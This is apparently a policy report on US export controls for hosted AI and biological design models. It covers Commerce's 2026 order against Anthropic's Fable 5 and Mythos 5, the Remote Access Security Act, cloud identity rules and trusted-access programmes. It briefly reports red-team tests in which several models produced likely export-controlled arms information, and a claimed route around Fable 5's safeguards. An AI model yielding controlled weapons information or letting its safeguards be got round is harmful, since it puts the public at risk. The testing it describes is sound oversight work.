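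The EAR does not cover published information, and much of what a chatbot tells its users is already public. Just Security gives three reasons why this exclusion does not protect every answer: a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that did not exist before, some of its training data may not meet the legal tests for being public, and an answer sent to one user is not a publication. The output of design tools is especially likely to fall outside the exclusion, because researchers use these tools to get sequences that nobody has published.

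The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested whether models can produce export-controlled information. With help from an expert who used to classify arms for the State Department, it asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of arms. In response to plain questions, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, and the test does not show how common such outputs are. They have not disclosed the categories, so it is unclear whether biology was among them.

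If a model's answer is an export, the 2009 opinion does not clearly identify the exporter. Just Security reasons that a foreigner who prompts an American model is the recipient, so the company that developed and runs the model is the most defensible choice. That company might be liable even if the user tricked the model, because civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault. A provider could reply that a laboratory submitting a protein structure is processing its own data and taking away the results, as the cloud customers BIS considered did. That argument is weaker when most of the technical content comes from the model.

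Compliance would be difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether technical information is controlled, and the answer also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A provider could hardly do all this before answering each query. Compliance may be somewhat easier for a design tool than for a chatbot, because the tool produces only a few kinds of output, which the provider could compare with known agents.

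The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) set stricter rules for biological agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, and for the technical data for making them. Under the EAR, an American company can send certain controlled biological technology to Australia Group countries without a licence. Under the ITAR, it needs authorisation for nearly every foreign recipient, and the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a protocol for making ricin might fall under the EAR and a method for weaponising anthrax spores under the ITAR. A hosted model might therefore be able to give a British user the ricin protocol without a licence, but not the anthrax method.

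These rules already affect people who test AI models for biological risks. Many of the specialists are foreign, and showing them a model's dangerous answers could be a deemed export even inside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues write that authorisation can take a month or more, while AI companies try to finish their tests in weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the obstacles to safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues want an exception for genuine tests, but they also think the rules usefully give companies a reason to find out what their models can produce, since they might be liable for controlled answers.

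An American laboratory could also need a licence to submit unpublished technical data on a listed pathogen to a model in another country, because the query sends that data abroad. Since 2016, BIS has not counted unclassified technology as exported while end-to-end encryption protects it, as long as the sender does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country and meets some technical conditions. Latham & Watkins explain that an export occurs when the sender gives a foreigner the means to read the data, such as a password or decryption key. The encryption rule helps a laboratory that stores files abroad, but probably not one that queries a model there, because the server would ordinarily have to decrypt the data to process it.

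### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced general-purpose models. On 12 June, it received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified transactions, and it takes effect without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly sends these letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

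The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a licence before the company could export, reexport or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees.

The government was concerned about cyberattacks, and biology was not among the reported reasons. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a company the administration called a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant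 asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said that the vulnerabilities found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

Anthropic disabled both models for all users within hours, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

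On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, whose terms Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not exempt anyone for Fable 5.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 also returned, but National Law Review reported later that month that only approved American institutions could use it. National Law Review also noted reports that OpenAI had accepted government approval rights over certain customers. The government thus had some influence over who could use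 these models even without a licence requirement.

### Did Commerce have the power?

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

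The letter may not have covered ordinary queries. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the letter applied to releasing the model and to sending or taking it out of the United States in any manner. Those words might refer only to the weights, but Anthropic evidently took them to include remote use, and Mayer Brown reads the letter the same way.

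On that reading, the letter contradicts the advisory opinions, which BIS still had on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so potential access alone is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt sees its answer but not its weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could answer that BIS gave its opinions on particular facts, and that in 2014 it expressly allowed for the possibility that technology could be exported through a hosted program. It might also point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains their own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. An expert can laboriously work out source code from a compiled program,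 yet the EAR do not treat showing the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

Distillation seems a poor reason to require a licence for a user's first query, since one answer reveals very little of the model, but it might justify a limit on how many queries a user can make. This could apply to biological models too, since Google forbids users of AlphaFold 3 to train a similar model on its outputs.

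The definition of technology is a separate difficulty, because the statute covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the item for which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary. Mondaq's analysis suggests that this may have been the first time Commerce treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

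Rozenshtein offers the best reply, which is that a model's answer could be information necessary to develop or use tools for cyberattacks, some of which the EAR cover. The department could then control dangerous answers without showing that a user had received the model. However, this argument would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute. Weights fit the definition more easily, but a control on weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but not ordinary users.

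The worldwide scope was also hard to justify. The section on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Commerce could reply that the emerging technology provision is a separate legal basis not tied to that list, and that a country-by-country rule would have been useless if Anthropic could not check who its users were. Yet the department exempted a list of named organisations two weeks later, so a narrower order was probably possible from the start, at least for Mythos 5.

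The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might also have argued that its models were exempt because they were widely disseminated. This argument looks weaker, because Anthropic's customers never receive the software.

A similar letter about a biological model could avoid some of these problems. The control list already names pathogens and toxins, so BIS could identify the items that a model's answers might help someone produce. BIS could also use its power to require licences for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, which Just Security describes as the usual basis for is-informed letters. But neither approach would establish that a query is a release of the model. BIS would have a stronger legal basis if it controlled dangerous outputs and told the provider to block them or obtain licences for them.

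Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The emergency powers act, the basis for many American sanctions, protects the free exchange of "informational materials", which Legion claimed include Fable 5 and its answers.

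No judgment in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been reported. The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a court might well find that there is nothing left to vacate. Legion could argue that the department is free to send another such letter, and courts sometimes let a case continue for that reason. Without a ruling, a provider that receives a similar letter will have to decide whether to comply or risk penalties.

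### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote use. Its supporters were mainly worried that Chinese companies could rent advanced chips they were not allowed to buy. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

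The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item elsewhere that is subject to American jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Access counts if it is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, although the bill would not lower the standard for criminal liability. BIS could then license and restrict remote access much as it does exports. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules, but would not need their approval.

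The bill became part of the dispute over the June letter. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would not be considering such a power if BIS already had it. Lawler's statement to the House that controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access supports this argument. But a bill that only one chamber has passed does not decide what existing law means, and another supporter of the bill, Representative Gabe Amo, said more cautiously that the law does not "explicitly cover" remote access.

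The House text applies to any foreign person and to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a supporter, described it more narrowly, saying that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. IAPS concludes that the text appears to cover finished software services, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models.

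The Senate bill, which Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced in December 2025, is narrower in three ways. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, it applies only to the governments, companies and people of the countries Baumgartner named, and the user must reach the item through infrastructure as a service, which means renting the computers themselves. Latham & Watkins report that the bill mentions training AI models that can help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. But that concerns people who use rented chips to build a model, not people who query one.

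As of 30 July 2026, the Senate had not voted on the bill, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The law firm thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence authorisation act. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile, according to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule of 19 November 2026 that removed ECCN 4E091 also tightened controls on chips that serve Chinese companies remotely.

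For a hosted biological model, the choice between the two texts would matter a great deal.

| Use from abroad | Present US law | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign laboratory queries an unpublished design model on a US server | Probably no export of the model; a controlled answer may be one | BIS could require a licence | Not covered |
| A foreign laboratory queries a hosted copy of an open-weights model, such as Evo 2 | The weights are not subject to the EAR | Weights not covered; the chips running them might be | Not covered |
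| A Chinese company rents listed chips to train its own biological model | Depends on the rules for rented chips | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |

No rule on remote access, however worded, would remove the limit in the second row. Even if BIS restricted use of the chips that run Evo 2, anyone it refused could still download the model's weights.

IAPS recommends widening the Senate text to cover managed platforms, including services on which a customer can train, fine-tune or operate an AI model. With that change, the bill could reach some users of biological models. A Chinese company that fine-tuned a protein model through an American provider would probably be using listed chips through a covered service, even though the protein model is not on the control list. An ordinary query to a finished model would probably remain outside the bill.

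Under either text, BIS would have to write rules before anything changed. For biology, it would first have to decide which models are dangerous enough to include. Providers would then have to find out which of their users are foreign. Under the House text, negligence could be enough to make the access unlawful. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, and a university group hosting a design tool for other scientists would probably be even less able to.

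## What would customer-identity rules for cloud infrastructure catch?

If the provider of a hosted model turns someone away, that person can still rent a cloud computer and run an open model on it. A check on cloud customers might therefore catch people whom a check on one model's users would miss. The Commerce Department has tried two versions of such a check. In January 2024, it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, but the proposal has not taken effect. In November 2026, it began requiring licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The first was meant to hinder hackers and the second to slow Chinese AI developers, so neither has a threshold or definition chosen for biology.

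### The proposal of January 2024

Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could find out who they were. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers and let it cut some of them off. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added duties concerning resellers and the training of large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out a single rule to carry out both orders.

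The rule would apply to infrastructure as a service, defined as processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". It would cover free trials, rentals of a whole physical machine, and managed rentals, where the provider looks after part of the configuration. Any American person or company offering such a product, including resellers, would have to comply. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would be exempt, because commenters had argued that covering them would go beyond the 2021 order.

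Each provider would write its own customer identification programme. It would collect at least every customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access or administer the account. For a company, it would collect the same details about anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25% of it. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

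The provider would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign owners. It could use documents or other methods that gave it a reasonable belief about who the person was. Its programme would have to state when it would refuse or close an account it could not verify. Americans would supply the same details, but the provider would not have to check them, so a foreigner would have a reason to claim to be American. Commerce asked for comments on whether the details would be enough to distinguish Americans from foreigners.

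Foreign resellers of American computing capacity would have to run similar programmes, and their American suppliers would have to make sure that they did. Providers would also report to Commerce when they knew that a foreign person was using their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. "Knowing" would mean much the same as it does in the EAR. The report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

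Commerce could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts. After an investigation, it could act against a particular foreigner with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of supplying them to others who did. It could also act against customers from an entire country if a significant number of people there were doing either.

Some people who commented on an earlier notice, in 2021, said that capable attackers would get around identity checks, and others said that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. The second objection is stronger for biological models than for large AI models. A foreign customer who needs thousands of chips has few other places to rent them, but one who wants to run OpenFold3 needs only one GPU.

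### What remains of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the training reports and the explicit duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. His own 2021 order remained, and it refers to people who sublet cloud services as well as those who rent them directly, so Commerce might still argue that the order covers a foreign reseller's customers. The 2021 order provides no similar basis for the training reports.

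Commerce could therefore still adopt the identity checks and the power to cut off accounts, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Its November 2026 cloud rule amended ten parts of the Commerce regulations, but not part 7, where the 2024 proposal would have gone. Because the proposal is not binding, it does not require American cloud companies to find out who their foreign customers are. Commerce also expected to give providers up to a year to comply with a final rule, so a version adopted now might not take full effect until late 2027.

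For biology, the loss of the training reports matters little. They would have covered only models that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities or tricking people into giving up passwords. A DNA model of any size would probably not have qualified. The power to cut off accounts was also limited to cyberattacks. If a provider had discovered a foreign customer designing a toxin on a rented machine, the proposal would not have let Commerce close the account on that ground.

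### The same model, rented, managed and hosted

Whether the 2024 proposal would have covered someone using a biological model depends on whether they could run software of their own choice.

Suppose the Brazilian laboratory rents a machine with an H100 from an American cloud company and installs Evo 2 on it. This is infrastructure as a service, so the company would have to verify that a Brazilian university had opened the account, how it paid and where it logged in from. It would not have to ask why the university wanted the machine. These requirements might not apply if the laboratory signed its contract with the company's Irish subsidiary, because foreign subsidiaries would not count as American providers. But if the subsidiary held an account with its American parent to resell capacity, it might still have to check the laboratory's identity as a foreign reseller.

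It is less clear whether the rules would cover managed platforms. A platform that lets customers upload their own model and code would probably be covered, since the operator has not chosen the software in advance, but one that only lets them pick a model from a fixed catalogue would probably not be. Fine-tuning a catalogue model is an intermediate case, because the customer brings data but usually runs the operator's program.

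Some commenters had asked Commerce to leave out platforms and finished software, and its reply was not entirely clear. The definition requires that customers be able to run software that is not predefined. But Commerce also said the definition covered every service in which customers contract for access to hardware they do not control, such as proxy services and networks that store copies of websites closer to their visitors. Customers of these services do not obviously run their own software, so Commerce may have intended a wider rule than the definition suggests.

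The 2024 proposal would most likely not have covered finished model services, the one kind of service whose operator receives every biological query, because their users cannot run other programs on them. A visitor to NVIDIA's hosted Evo 2, for example, can run only what NVIDIA provides there. If a foreign company offered a model on machines rented from Amazon, Amazon would have had to identify the company but not the scientists querying the model, because the company sells them the model's answers and does not resell infrastructure.

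### The rule in force since November 2026

Chinese companies have been unable to buy the most advanced American chips lawfully for several years. But they appeared to be free to rent the same chips in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia grew quickly to serve them, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November, before public comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

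The main part for cloud users is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to certain companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip computing power used in American export rules. The companies covered are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

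Under the headquarters test, a Chinese drug company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. An independent scientist with a Chinese passport who rents a machine in Berlin does not seem to count, since she is not a company. It is less clear whether universities count, because BIS's summary of the rule refers to companies, whereas Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the test as covering entities located in the listed countries or controlled by people there.

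The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that work as a unified whole, even if only software links them. The rule does not exempt data centres that American companies run abroad, and it contains none of the usual licence exceptions. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

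The licence requirement can also arise long after a chip has left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia begins supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres already supplying these companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

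BIS made one exception, for computing power used only to run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. WilmerHale notes that the exception excludes anything designed or used to generate new content. A protein-design service would therefore not qualify.

According to the National Law Review article, the rule does not by its terms cover computing power that a foreign customer rents in a US data centre, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company that rented a thousand H100s to train a biological model could therefore fall under the rule if the chips were in Malaysia but not if they were in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the Virginia provider to verify the company's identity.

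### Asking the customer's customers

A company selling chips to a foreign data centre now has to look into the data centre's customers. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's customer checks and be able to produce them. The checks should establish whether anyone in China or the other listed places directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. If the data centre will not or cannot give enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

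Sellers must also warn buyers about later changes of use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that access through an intermediary counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a broker in another country.

This gives BIS some influence over identity checks in countries where it has no inspectors. American rules may not require a data centre operator in Thailand to check small customers, but the operator will find it harder to buy American chips if it cannot show who its customers are. It has to ask customers about ownership, because BIS wants to know whether they are Chinese. It could do this without learning whether a customer works on proteins or online advertising.

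The rule also covers customers who train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Singapore firm that rents chips in Malaysia and offers a protein-design model to Chinese drug companies might therefore bring the data centre under the rule, even though no Chinese company rents anything from it. It is unclear whether answering queries counts as "providing" a model, or whether the firm would have to supply the model itself. The question may seldom matter for biology, because the threshold is so high.

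### Twelve million TPP, in biological terms

A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them together just exceed the 12 million threshold. That is a small cluster for a developer of general-purpose AI, and less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy in a year without a licence.

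The threshold is far above the computing power needed to run a biological model. A single H100 running OpenFold3 provides about 0.13% of it, and a server of eight H100s running the largest Evo 2 provides about 1%. A Chinese company could rent 94 such servers at one data centre and still be under the threshold.

Training takes more computing power, but the threshold concerns how much hardware a customer can use at once, and a customer with less hardware can train for longer. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Training rarely gets close to that peak, so suppose it runs at a third of it. The largest Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, on the earlier estimate, and 757 H100s would perform that many in about three months.

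| Task | Operations | Hardware assumed | Share of the TPP threshold | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run OpenFold3 | — | 1 H100 | 0.13% | — |
| Run the largest Evo 2 | — | 8 H100s (a generous assumption) | 1.1% | — |
| Train RoseTTAFold | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | 1 H100 | 0.13% | About two weeks |
| Train a model the size of Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 757 H100s | Just under 100% | About three months |
| Train a model at the old 10²⁶ threshold | 10²⁶ | 757 H100s | Just under 100% | Nearly 13 years |

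*The times assume one-third of peak speed. A dash marks a cell that does not apply.*

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but this would not change the conclusions much. A developer training a general-purpose model with 10²⁶ operations would have to exceed the threshold, because it could not wait the 13 years that training below it would take. A developer training a biological model as large as the largest published ones could stay below the threshold and finish within three months, or use half as many chips and finish in six. Section 744.24 might therefore catch a Chinese company that was in a hurry to train a very large biological model abroad. It would be unlikely to catch one that was prepared to wait, and it would not catch one that only wanted to run an existing model.

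There is some doubt about whose computing power BIS will add together. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre or group of linked data centres, which suggests that 95 Chinese drug companies with one eight-GPU server each would together exceed the threshold of 12 million TPP. Katten's summary instead refers to supplying more than that amount to a single company. On WilmerHale's reading, a small biotechnology firm could lose its rented server because larger Chinese customers used the same data centre.

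Two other parts of the export rules may affect more biological users than the threshold does. BIS says a 2023 control already requires a licence for chips sent to a data centre if a Chinese company is its exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than half of the computing power. Neither WilmerHale nor National Law Review mentions a minimum size for this test, so a Chinese drug company that rented most of a small cluster in Malaysia might trigger the requirement with a few dozen chips.

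The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for any use, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An American supplier now needs a licence to sell the Brazilian laboratory an H100 for running its downloaded copy of Evo 2. The laboratory could instead rent one from an American cloud company, which can put chips in Brazil without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month.

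### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. The November rule does not withdraw that advice altogether, but it narrows it considerably, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

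WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS all the power it is using. The rule appears to regulate foreign companies that provide a service, as well as the chips they use to provide it. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed and which BIS probably would not have needed if it already had the power.

BIS can reasonably defend such a rule for new shipments. The licence requirement applies to chips, which are on the control list, and export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with an item. A rule against selling chips to a data centre with certain customers is similar to one against selling them to a factory that makes missiles. BIS can also argue that the EAR already define a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, which would cover an operator that later takes on large Chinese customers.

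The argument is weaker for data centres that were already serving such customers on 19 November. Their chips are being used as before, so it is not obvious that anyone has exported, reexported or transferred anything. The rule requires these operators to get a licence within 90 days, but WilmerHale points out that it does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. Morrison Foerster reports that operators who continue without one "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to restrict later shipments than a penalty for the present use.

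BIS also claims that much of the earlier renting was already unlawful. The 2023 control covered chips sent abroad "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, and BIS now reads this to include chips sent to a third country mainly so that a Chinese company can rent them. The rule did not say so expressly, as the *Toaster* article points out, and BIS seemed to accept the practice for years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, but BIS says that companies in violation should report themselves.

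Even if BIS wins all of these arguments, its new power over chips would help it little with a small protein model that runs on one GPU, or with queries to a model on a server in the United States.

### Identity and content

| Biological use | 2024 proposal, if it were in force | Export rules since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian university rents one H100 from an American cloud company to run Evo 2 | Provider verifies the customer | Rental not covered |
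| A Chinese drug company rents 40 H100s in Malaysia for protein design | Covered only if the operator is an American provider or resells its capacity | Below the threshold; the 50% test might apply |
| The same company rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a biological model | Same as above | Licence needed for the chips |
| The same company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Provider verifies the customer | Not covered |
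| A foreign scientist queries a finished model through an API | Probably not covered | Not covered on American servers; elsewhere, only if the service supplies restricted companies above the threshold |

Neither set of rules would give anyone access to a protein or DNA sequence. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider's record of the Brazilian laboratory would have been the same whether it was improving a yeast enzyme or altering a toxin. The November rule requires slightly more knowledge of what a customer is doing. A data centre that claims the exception for recommender systems has to know that the customer runs one, and someone has to ask whether a customer trains models for Chinese companies. But these questions are about the customer's type of business, and the answer "drug discovery" covers almost all biological work, whether or not it worries biosecurity experts.

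Identity alone is still useful when the authorities already have a name. A provider could refuse a customer on a government list of restricted parties, unless the customer rented through an unlisted company. The records would also help after an incident. Police investigating someone who had ordered suspicious DNA could ask cloud companies whether that person had rented a GPU, when, and from where. They could learn whether the suspect had access to enough computing power to run a design tool, but not which tool the suspect ran or what it produced.

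The well-resourced actors whom Moulange and colleagues worried about are among the least likely to stand out in these records. A state weapons programme could set up a laboratory with a plausible name, a bank account and an address in an unrestricted country. Its cloud rental would look like that of any small biotechnology company.

A government could require cloud companies to inspect what their customers run, but drug companies would then be reluctant to put unpublished designs on those companies' machines. The provider would also need biologists, or software written by them, to tell dangerous sequences from ordinary ones across what may be hundreds of different tools, while the operator of a single hosted model has to understand only one.

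## How do providers decide who may query a biological model?

A company that hosts a biological model can check people when they request an account and check what they send afterwards. The limits on well-known hosted design tools mostly concern volume and commercial use. General AI laboratories now ask life scientists for much more, including proof of who they are, where they work and what they want to do.

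### Limits on hosted design tools

Limits such as AlphaFold Server's daily quota and NVIDIA's cap on requests to its hosted Evo 2 reduce the operators' costs and protect their commercial interests. The limits would also slow someone who wanted thousands of designs, but they would give the operator little information about that person.

Companies such as Tamarind Bio, Neurosnap and Rowan offer biological tools through easier interfaces or alongside other services. Carter and Butchello note that these companies did not build their platforms to reduce biosecurity risk, although their ordinary access practices may partly serve that purpose. For instance, paying by card leaves a record that investigators could later follow up.

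Some developers have restricted access specifically for safety. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, announced tiered access to the data and tools from a study of how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The researchers had concluded that some of the material could help people get around the screening.

### Trusted access at the general AI laboratories

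General-purpose models now matter here because they can operate design tools themselves. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, the company gave its Mythos 5.1 model open-source tools for designing and folding proteins, then sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs bound, compared with the 10–15% typical in the field. Anthropic chose the targets and reported the results, so other groups should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figure. If it is roughly right, a scientist with little experience of design tools could get good binders by asking a general model to run them.

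Anthropic offers one model under two names. Fable 5.1, the public version, has safeguards that send life sciences research queries to the company's Opus models instead. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted customers. Life scientists get it through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. At the September launch, the programme had enrolled its first participants and only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign partners. Anthropic also checks what applicants for free research credits plan to do, by putting their proposals through a biosecurity assessment.

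OpenAI has a programme for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. OpenAI asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against misuse by their own staff, and a named person who oversees access. A customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

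OpenAI's more specialised models for life scientists, GPT-Rosalind, have two access tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers more advanced work with more capable models, and an organisation with Discovery access must pass a further review to get it. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, monitoring is stricter for Discovery than for Research, so organisations face looser monitoring once they pass the further review. This is reasonable if the review is good at identifying trustworthy organisations, but it gives less protection against a dishonest employee of one that has passed.

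An authorised member of staff applies on behalf of a company or large institution and describes the intended research. A verified owner or administrator then accepts the terms. OpenAI says one of its application forms for life scientists ends with a government ID check and a request for basic business information. OpenAI thus verifies the organisation and the people who act for it, and relies on the organisation to choose suitable users among its people. Approved customers may not offer the model to outsiders through their own products or services.

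### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four levels

These programmes cover a few companies' models, whereas Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for biological tools generally, including those that university groups make. Under the framework, how much a user has to prove depends on four risk levels, and the conditions can be lighter for an API.

A developer would set the risk level by considering how someone could misuse the tool. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, adapted from work by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. The level can rise if the developer trained or validated the model on new experimental data, especially data on pathogens. It can also rise if the model can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature or works across many kinds of organism.

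| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model trained on diverse protein or DNA sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
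| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Users would count as identifiable and legitimate if they passed an automated check of their email address or phone number and showed a connection to a relevant institution or group. An institutional email address might be enough to show that connection, as might a reasonable explanation from someone without one. A provider that did not know the institution could look at the institution's website.

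A user who also needs a reason for access would go through a closer identity check, such as a video call or a look at a government ID. The provider would want some evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference papers. For the full version of a level 4 tool, the provider would verify the project itself by asking for grant documents or contacting someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

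Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from those that DNA synthesis companies make on their customers. When an ordered sequence resembles that of a pathogen or toxin, the companies often also ask for approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are enough for design tools, because the tools supply no physical material. They would want more oversight for a tool that also controls laboratory robots.

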